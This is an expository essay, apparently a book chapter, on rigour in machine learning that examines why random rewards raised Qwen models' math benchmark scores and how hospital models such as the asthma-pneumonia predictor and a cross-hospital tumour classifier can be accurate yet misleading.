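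*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the charge that machine learning is alchemy to the way its writer teaches the history of cryptography, which he also likens to alchemy before it had a theory. On that view, alchemy is a stage that machine learning might outgrow. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less sure. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nguyen observes that medicine also uses treatments nobody fully understands, yet nobody calls it alchemy. The difference, on this account, is that other sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell. In deep learning, it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training algorithm or the data, and the rival explanations of batch normalization have this problem.

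Nguyen separates *epistemic rigour*, the standards that produce scientific understanding, from *operational rigour*, the testing and monitoring that make a system dependable in use. In aircraft design, operational rigour depends on epistemic rigour. Nguyen argues that in AI it has replaced epistemic rigour, and that scaling has weakened the incentive to change this, since adding data and computing power improves a model whether or not anyone knows why. Exceptions include scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss before it is trained, and a theory of extremely wide networks, which predicts how the best learning rate changes with a model's size. The theory's prediction is close to the kind of guidance Rahimi found missing.

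For most results, though, several explanations fit equally well, and researchers often propose them only after seeing the result, as happened when random rewards raised language models' math scores. Researchers cannot choose between such explanations by collecting more held-out scores, because all the explanations were built to fit the scores. They need an experiment that disables the supposed cause and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

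## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In 2025, a group of researchers tested a method that trains language models to do mathematics by rewarding correct answers. They assigned the rewards by coin flip instead, left the rest of the training alone, and found that one popular model's score still rose by most of the usual amount. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation of the method's success, which is that the model learns from the rewards. There are now at least five explanations of the coin-flip result, and none fits all the evidence.

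### How the training works

A language model writes one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Developers first train it on a huge body of text (pretraining). They can then improve its mathematics by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe as a repeated cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 16.
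2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

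The formula in step 3 comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used in most of the experiments below. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

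The natural explanation of RLVR's success is that correct feedback teaches the model which reasoning works. Unlike internal covariate shift, this explanation leads to a definite prediction. If the checking program accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the right ones, the learning signal is in theory proportional to 1 − a − b. With coin flips, a and b are both one half, so no signal remains. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that fits this well. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, reached 75.9% on a mathematics test with no rewards reversed and 72.0% when the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. It learned nothing when they reversed half.

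### Coin flips instead of an answer key

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has seven billion parameters and extra pretraining in mathematics. They chose it partly because so much other RLVR research used it. Their main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before reinforcement learning. They then trained it with several different rewards.

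| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random, instead of 50%, eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. Rewarding none of them had no effect, as expected, because every advantage is then zero.

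Other families of models behaved as the natural explanation predicts. Random rewards gave Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models little or no gain, and sometimes made them worse. The effect was also much weaker on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards clearly worked best on that test, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

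Shao and colleagues then looked at how the model's answers had changed. Before training, 65% of the answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote out the supposed output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

That is only a correlation, so they intervened. When they forced every answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. They also tried withholding rewards from answers that contained code. The gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but on MATH-500 the gain from rewarding wrong answers was as large as before. More use of code therefore explains some of the improvement, but not all of it. It also doesn't explain why random rewards would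 increase the use of code.

### Clipping

Random advantages average zero whatever the model writes. Even if most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct, that does not explain the higher scores, because most of the penalised answers would have been correct too and the two effects cancel.

Shao and colleagues traced the missing push to a safeguard in GRPO called clipping, which depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With the usual setting, only downward pushes have an effect once the ratio passes 1.2, and only upward pushes have an effect below 0.8. Under random rewards, the pushes balance while the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, the pushes that still have an effect move the token's probability back toward it.

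These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token can only be pulled up, never down. A token that starts at 0.5 can be pulled down at 0.6 and up at 0.4. Random rewards should therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python.

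Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by switching it off in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code and accuracy over 650 training steps. However, when they repeated the unclipped training from different random starting points, some runs improved a great deal and others got worse. They left the exact mechanism to future work.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, ran the same ablation on the same model and got the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and their clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that, at their settings, the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only sizes, and a small bias in one direction adds up over thousands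 of steps while random pushes mostly cancel.

Even so, a gain that appears without clipping needs another cause. Yet Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation in an abstract they revised in February 2026, two months after Chen and colleagues' paper.

The disagreement is less surprising given how much these runs vary. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could greatly raise or lower a model's score under GRPO and a related algorithm, but hardly changed it under simpler algorithms. In a toy problem of choosing among options, with no language model, they found that GRPO drifted towards the options that were likelier at the start, while a basic algorithm called REINFORCE did not. This supports the idea that GRPO amplifies existing tendencies, whether or not clipping is the cause.

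### Contamination

A model's pretraining text may also contain benchmark problems, often with their solutions. This form of data leakage, called *contamination*, is hard to avoid when the training text is a large part of the internet.

Wu and colleagues tested for memorization by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. One problem broke off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed it exactly, with a question about powers of 2, and solved it, while Llama produced a different question about divisors. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen models, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any of the problems.

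A model probably couldn't do this without having seen the problems, so MATH-500 is a poor measure of Qwen's reasoning. To test whether contamination also explains the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards raised its performance steadily, until a typical answer was better than the best of 16 from the original model. Random rewards gave marginal, unstable gains on expressions with five steps, and these gains faded with ten steps. Reversed rewards quickly ruined the model.

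The experimenters concluded that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains. The experiment doesn't fully justify that conclusion, because the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were pure calculation, with no words to interpret. Their answers were long decimals, so the experimenters had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with one that measured closeness to the correct answer. A model might be strong at competition problems but weak at ten-step arithmetic, and its strength could then still matter on MATH-500.

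Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was too low. Researchers often wrap each question in a chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, and Qwen's base models score much lower with one than without. Much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

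Shao and colleagues also found that the model was so sensitive to its prompt that meaningless placeholder text could raise its score. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt, without any training. If this means percentage points, as in their paper, it nearly equals the gain from random rewards. A well-prompted original model would have been a better baseline than the one that scored 49.4%.

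### Model strength and entropy

Chen and colleagues next examined *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers, and found that scores could improve whether it fell or rose. It fell when clipping was on and rose when clipping was off. Other researchers had improved models just by training them to be more confident, which lowers entropy, and random rewards might have worked in the same way. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its score fluctuated without improving much. Greater confidence also doesn't guarantee better scores, because a model can become more confident in wrong answers.

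They themselves argue that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random rewards, before the training became unstable and the score collapsed. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, also gained. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way, although it may well be contaminated too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that such surprising results depend on whether the model is already good at the task.

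Chen and colleagues say this overturns the view that only contaminated Qwen models benefit. The smaller model's result suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce the effect. But they also report that the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama model's gain cannot show that the effect occurs without contamination.

The mathematics behind their explanation has a larger gap. Suppose c of the G answers to a problem are correct. With true rewards, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantages of the correct answers add up to

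c × (G − c) / G.

Chen and colleagues define the damage from random rewards as the part of this total that the correct answers lose, and they prove that the expected damage is also c × (G − c) / G. For 16 answers, that is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct, so a strong model suffers less damage. But the formula is symmetrical, so a weak model with only 2 correct answers also loses just 1.75. Because the expected loss equals the entire total, random rewards don't reinforce correct answers on average, however strong the model is. A further theorem shows that less of a strong model's damage comes from rewarding wrong answers, but it too describes only losses. The theory may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why they go up.

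### Memorised shortcuts

Contamination alone does not explain why the model scored only 49.4% before the training, or how worthless rewards could help it recall memorised answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that the training switches on a shortcut from the question to the stored answer.

Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. The model became worse at modelling the text in general but better at producing those answers. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

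They then looked for the shortcut inside the network, using questions the model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. When they restored part of the weights in layers 18 to 20 to their earlier values, accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy barely changed on questions the training had not affected, and stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. Like the noise experiment on batch normalization, this test disables only the suspected cause.

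One weakness is that Yan and colleagues had picked questions that the original model got wrong, yet in this test the original model got 78% of them right. Many of the questions can't have been far beyond its ability, and its earlier failures may have been partly due to chance or to the conditions of the first test.

The other weakness concerns MinervaMath, a second benchmark that Yan and colleagues also treat as contaminated. Resetting the same layers cut accuracy on MinervaMath from 88% to 72%. But Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that the model had memorised this benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 0.4% of them, about the same as on LiveMathBench. If that is right, layers 18 to 20 contribute something besides memorised answers.

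Yan and colleagues accept that memory is not the only cause. Random rewards also produced small gains on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model was learning to set out its solutions properly. They also built a detector for the shortcut and weakened the relevant part of the network whenever the detector fired. This reversed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 answers that had gone from wrong to right, and the detector never fired on LiveMathBench. The shortcut therefore seems to be real, but most of the gains remained, and some of those may rely on memory stored elsewhere in the network.

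### Reachability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied the question in OLMo-2, whose developers have released checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at many points in its training. They compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with a slightly later one, trained on another 5 billion tokens from a selected mixture of high-quality and task-focused text. They tested both on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so neither could have memorised the questions.

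If Chen and colleagues are right, the result depends on how many of the sampled answers are correct. So Mao and colleagues held the answers fixed. They collected answers from each checkpoint, assigned rewards at random, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same rewards. They did this 16 times for each combination.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
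|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the answers than the earlier one did, regardless of which checkpoint wrote them. The number of correct answers that happened to be rewarded was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

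The 4.5-point average gain is less reliable than the 13.7-point average, though, because it comes almost entirely from one run. That run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounting for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Without its best run, the 13.7-point average would still be almost 12. Since the later checkpoint was better at the task from the start, the experiment is evidence against Chen and colleagues' mechanism but doesn't contradict their broader observation that stronger models gain more.

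In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint that scored 20.5% and replaced every training question with a string of random tokens. In one version, they kept the surrounding instruction, which told the model to solve the maths problem, show its reasoning and put the final answer on its own line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The rewards were random in both versions. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5% on real problems. Without it, every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

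The instruction seems to prompt the model to behave as if it were doing mathematics, and the training can then strengthen some of that behaviour by luck. Memorised answers to the training questions can't explain the result, because there were no questions. Clipping alone can't explain it, because both versions used the same algorithm. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

Mao and colleagues sum up their view with the term *reachability*, the highest average score that training can achieve from a given checkpoint under fixed rules and a fixed budget. They describe three stages in OLMo-2's development. Early on, even correct rewards hardly helped. By the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. At the later checkpoint in the table, random rewards added 26.8 points when the model wrote fresh answers as it trained,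 because scores rose sharply in four of the eight runs. But across twelve checkpoints from this third stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

Reachability is a useful measurement because two checkpoints with the same score can respond very differently to training. It is nearly circular as an explanation, though, since saying that a model improved because its reachability was high mostly repeats that training could improve it. Mao and colleagues offer one independent check. Ordinary training on worked solutions with the numbers hidden became most effective at roughly the same stage. They say that they have not found the mechanism, and that it could be as shallow as a more reliable way of producing answers the model could already give.

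### What the comparisons separated

A researcher who saw only the 29.1-point rise in the score of the model trained on correct rewards would have had no reason to doubt that the training had taught it mathematics. The rise could also have come from a habit of writing Python, a side effect of the algorithm, memorised answers or a badly chosen prompt. Several of these explanations could be true together, but they have different implications for whether the model had learned any mathematics. Researchers began to separate them only by running comparisons that changed the rewards, the layers or the wording of the prompt.

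Correct feedback can still be useful despite those comparisons, since it was the only kind that gave steady improvement on Wu and colleagues' clean arithmetic. Correct and random rewards also probably raised scores in different ways. Under correct rewards, the model used Python more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. The difference between 29.1 and 21.4 is therefore not safe evidence that correct rewards taught the model only 7.7 points' worth of mathematics.

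The finding also cast doubt on other research. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods for training a model with very little feedback, one using the model's own majority vote and the other a single example. On Qwen models, both worked about as well as correct rewards, but they often failed on other families. Lipton and Steinhardt had criticised this kind of failure to identify the source of a gain in 2018. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several families of models and including random rewards as a control, much as a drug trial includes a placebo.

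Researchers still disagree about whether clipping matters, because two groups ran the same ablation and got opposite results. They also disagree about how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 comes from memorization. Contamination is well documented for Qwen on MATH-500, but it cannot explain OLMo-2's gains on newly generated problems, so the two models may have improved for different reasons.

Mao and colleagues suggest two further tests. One is to give the model many attempts at each problem before and after random-reward training. If the training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the score for a single attempt should rise, while the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts should stay about the same. The other is to ask equivalent questions in different words and see whether the answers agree.

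## Two hospital models and what their accuracy shows

Batch normalization and random rewards raised the question of what justifies a claim about a training method, and hospital models raise the same question about a decision to send one patient home and keep another. In a well-known pneumonia study, models predicted deaths accurately partly because of the treatment patients had already received. In a newer experiment, a tumour classifier scored almost perfectly on slides from its own hospital, where it could also use traces of how the slides were prepared.

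### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project across several institutions that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers chose to use logistic regression on patients instead.

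The reason was a rule that another, more readable method had found in the data: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The models had 46 measurements of each patient but no record of the treatment, so their predictions linked its benefit to asthma instead.

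The project measured accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.2, and two survivors had 0.3 and 0.1. The model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its predicted risks are too low.

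On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On a second, with 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

Some invented numbers show how the asthma rule can be right as a prediction and dangerous as a guide to admission.

| Patients | Care they received | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 36 | 4% |
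| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 9,000 | 990 | 11% |

Altogether, 56 of the 1,000 asthma patients die (5.6%), compared with 11% of the others. A model with no information about care will correctly predict a lower risk for asthma patients. But if the hospital relies on that prediction and gives them all ordinary care, and they die at the 20% rate, 200 will die instead of 56.

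Testing on held-out data from the same hospital would favor the dangerous rule that asthma lowers risk. Ranking these 10,000 patients by that rule gives an AUC of about 0.53. The opposite rule is safer for deciding whom to admit, but its AUC is about 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

If the data included the care patients received, even a simple model could find the 20%. That figure might still be misleading, since doctors may have picked the mildest asthma cases for ordinary care. Predicting what will happen under a new admission policy means answering a causal question, like Cox's question about X-rays.

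### Reading and repairing the model

The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, for example by removing that variable or retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the network because nobody could tell what other similar patterns it had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with an interpretable model, which adds up separate contributions:

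risk score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(temperature) + … + g1(age, cancer) + …

Training determines the shape of each f and g. A doctor can view each f as a graph and each g, which covers a pair of variables, as a heat map. The model converts the total score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises that risk to about 23%.

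They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

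The neural network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at roughly 0.86 on the pneumonia data, so the interpretable model was almost as accurate. On the readmission data, it was as accurate as the best black-box model. But the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues presented it by showing the six largest terms for each of three patients. A doctor could check any one term's graph but could hardly check them all.

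The pneumonia model had learned the asthma pattern, and it also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains these patterns too. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that the 1990s network had probably also learned such patterns, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had not found them. If so, the project was right to worry about what else the network had learned. The graphs also showed that the heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate that way.

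A doctor can easily repair the model by flattening the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but the repair is harder to justify. The asthma patients in the held-out data also received intensive care, so the repair will probably lower the model's score on that data. The score also cannot show how far to redraw the graph, so the justification has to come from medical knowledge. Retraining without the asthma variable may not solve the problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations and change when variables are added or removed, so some of asthma's apparent benefit could move to a related variable, such as wheezing.

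Doctors also noticed the asthma rule because they already knew it was absurd. They might have accepted an equally misleading pattern that agreed with their expectations, as the Colorado judge did with District N.

### A tumour classifier at two hospitals

One safeguard is to test a model at another site. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The network classified small patches of stained-tissue images that pathologists had already labelled. The training patches all came from one Dutch hospital, Radboud University Medical Center. They trained the network five times from different random starting points, each time holding back two of the hospital's ten slides.

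The network's average AUC was 0.98 on the held-back slides and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina. The second hospital prepares and stains its tissue differently, so its patches tested the network under distribution shift. The network ranked about 6% of pairs wrongly there, compared with 2% at its own hospital. It had evidently learned something about tumours that did not depend on one hospital's staining, which testing at its own hospital alone could not have shown.

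Pizzochero and Ratti use the experiment to ask whether such outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense. In that sense, a theory *predicts* evidence it was not built to fit and *accommodates* evidence it was built to fit. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating it. Held-out patches look like the stronger kind of evidence, the predicted kind, because the network never trained on them.

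Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, for the following reasons:

1. Training selects one setting of the network's weights out of all the possible ones, much as a scientist selects a theory.
2. It selects for patterns that recur across many images, and not for individual images.
3. A held-out patch from the same hospital contains the same patterns as the training patches, both those of tumours and those of the hospital's staining. A correct output on it is therefore pure accommodation.
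4. A patch from the second hospital shares the tumour patterns but not the staining, so a correct output on it is partly accommodation and partly prediction.
5. If a patch shared no patterns at all with the training data, a correct output would be luck.

They then try to measure the mixture. The network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, which they scale to a length of 1. The *prediction score* of a patch is

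S = (average distance to the k nearest training patches) / √2.

The numbers are never negative, so no two lists can be further apart than √2, and S runs from 0 (pure accommodation) to 1 (pure prediction). With k = 10, the median S for correctly classified patches from the second hospital was 0.11, and the highest was 0.36. For misclassified patches the median was 0.19. Among the correct outputs, the network's confidence tended to fall as S rose (rank correlation −0.85). They conclude that most successful outputs are much closer to accommodation than to prediction, and that a model is most likely to fail where it would have to predict in the philosophers' sense.

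The same pattern appeared in ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters. Pizzochero and Ratti hid 15% of the amino acids in 300 proteins that were added to a database about five years after the model's training data ended. For the hidden amino acids that ESM-2 filled in correctly, the median S was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on k.

### Does the prediction score measure prediction?

In a footnote, Pizzochero and Ratti report the median S for correctly classified held-out patches. As k rose from 1 to 1,000, the median ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 for the first hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 for the second. These scores are almost the same, even though Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the first set is pure accommodation and the second is a mixture. They take the similarity as further evidence that the second set is mostly accommodation, but it could equally mean that S is not sensitive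 to the difference between the hospitals.

There is reason to expect that, because S measures distance in the network's own representation, and a network that has learned to ignore staining will place patches from both hospitals close together. The better a model handles a shift, the smaller the shift will look by this measure. The network also computes its answer directly from the same 512 numbers, so a patch that it classifies correctly and confidently will tend to lie near training patches of the same class. The link between S and confidence is therefore not independent evidence. Measuring the distance with a separate network, or with the colours of the original images, would be a better test.

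Pizzochero and Ratti consider the objection that their argument would also turn Einstein's prediction of the bending of starlight into accommodation, since older data already contained gravitational patterns. They answer that Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from the data, whereas the constraints on a machine-learning model are generic. But the constraints on their own network were not entirely generic. During training they randomly varied the brightness and colour of the patches, which builds in the assumption that such differences do not matter to the diagnosis. This may be part of why the network worked at the second hospital. They could test this by training it again without the colour changes.

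The measurement therefore only weakly supports the claim that successful outputs are mostly accommodation. Their advice about evidence is stronger, and it does not depend on S. Held-out slides from the first hospital cannot reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut such as that hospital's staining, so success under a distribution shift is better evidence. They accept that such success can strongly support a model even if the success isn't pure prediction.

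But testing the model at a second hospital would not necessarily have exposed the problem with the asthma rule. If that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care, the rule would have predicted just as well there. The rule becomes dangerous only when doctors act on the model and change the care these patients receive.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Hospitals would have little reason to accept a black box if they could always use a readable model without losing accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's own Rashomon effect undermines his view that accuracy usually requires complexity. If many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a simple model must exist, so researchers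 can know it is worth looking for. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noisy data tend to have more of these near-equal models, and concludes that black boxes have "no performance advantage" over interpretable ones.

The pneumonia results fit this well, but recent benchmarks do not support it as a general rule. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on tables of data using Elo ratings, as in chess. The Explainable Boosting Machine, from the same family as Caruana and colleagues' model, scored 1292 at its best. LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, scored 1532. By the usual Elo formula, LightGBM would win on about 80% of datasets.

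Since then, networks pretrained on many other tables have moved further ahead. *TabAbax* (2026) reports an October 2026 leaderboard of 142 datasets. The best linear entry trailed the best method for each dataset by 29% on average, compared with 17% for LightGBM and 8% for the leading model. The leaderboard doesn't include Explainable Boosting Machines, so it doesn't show how far behind those models are now.

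Such percentages can make a small difference look large. On the pneumonia data, logistic regression ranked 15.7% of pairs wrongly and the additive model 14.2%. That is 9% fewer errors, but a difference of only 0.015 in AUC. Whether it matters depends on how many patients it affects and what a hospital gives up to get it.

An interpretable model's accuracy also depends on the kind of data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables acting together. Images are an extreme case. An additive model with a separate graph for each pixel of a tissue slide would tell a pathologist nothing and would probably classify tumours badly. Rudin's argument is a good reason to try an interpretable model first, especially on noisy medical records,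 but it does not guarantee that one will be as accurate.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The Rashomon effect is also a problem because models that perform almost equally well can disagree about individual patients. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. By their main test, all but two of the models in the main experiments were statistically indistinguishable from the best model in their group.

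Yet the copies sometimes gave conflicting diagnoses for the same image. This happened for 1.2% of images with one blood-cell design and 50% with one breast-ultrasound design. An image counted as conflicting if even one of the 50 copies differed from the rest, so the 50% figure does not mean that the copies were evenly split on half the images. The ultrasound dataset was also small, with 546 training images and 156 test images.

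"Indistinguishable" needs similar care, because the main test compares overall error rates and easily misses real differences. In an image-by-image comparison on abdominal scans, only 12% of the copies of one design were indistinguishable from the best on the test data, so some of the disagreement came from models that really were worse. But when two equally good copies give a patient different diagnoses, their average accuracy does not justify preferring one answer to the other. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats a legal phrase, "crisis of justifiability", for the same problem in lending. This problem is separate from whether the applicant is owed reasons for the decision.

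Replacing a small network with a larger one raised accuracy on breast ultrasound from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Lockfisch and colleagues also let groups of up to ten copies answer only when they were unanimous and passed the other cases to a doctor. This generally made the answers more accurate and more consistent, but on some chest X-rays every copy was wrong. Requiring unanimity would not have exposed the asthma rule either, because the rule would help any model predict accurately on those records.

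### Explanations added afterwards

A hospital could also keep the black box and explain its outputs with a separate method. One of the most widely used is LIME, which explains a single output as follows:

1. Make many altered versions of the case, for example by hiding different parts of an image.
2. Run the black box on each of them.
3. Fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original.
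4. Report the largest weights in the linear model as the reasons for the output.

The other common method, SHAP, takes the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk. It divides this difference among the patient's measurements, so that the shares add up to it exactly. LIME's weights need not add up to any set total, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes. Because LIME alters cases at random, repeated runs may also give different reasons for the same output, according to *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026).

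Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three different networks to find lung cancer in CT scans. The networks' outputs correlated with one another at about 0.99, but LIME's explanations of those outputs correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached the same diagnoses through fundamentally different reasoning.

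That may be true, but they did not report how well two runs of LIME agree on the same network, so some of the disagreement could come from LIME itself. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) made that comparison when it tested how grouping numerical measurements into bins changes explanations. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. SHAP's explanations shifted by about 5% with three bins, enough to reorder the middle-ranked variables, often while the predictions hardly changed. The top-ranked variables stayed the same throughout.

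*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows a similar mixture of stability and disagreement. Li invented a formula for credit scores, trained five accurate models on data from it, and applied SHAP to each. SHAP ranked recent credit inquiries first and length of credit history second for every model, matching the formula, but it reversed the order of the other two variables for two of the models. Post-hoc explanations therefore seem more reliable for the most important variables than for the rest.

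Li also argues that explaining can improve prediction. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations, another uses them to predict, and a third revises the instructions. The system predicted better than the rival methods on three tasks, including patient survival. But an explanation such as "asthma lowers the risk" can improve prediction and still be wrong about causes.

A post-hoc explanation could well have revealed the asthma rule, which was a strong pattern in a single variable. A simpler check, such as switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and watching the predicted risk fall, could have revealed it too. But an accurate account of how a model uses asthma doesn't explain why asthma patients survived, and the doctors had to supply that explanation themselves.

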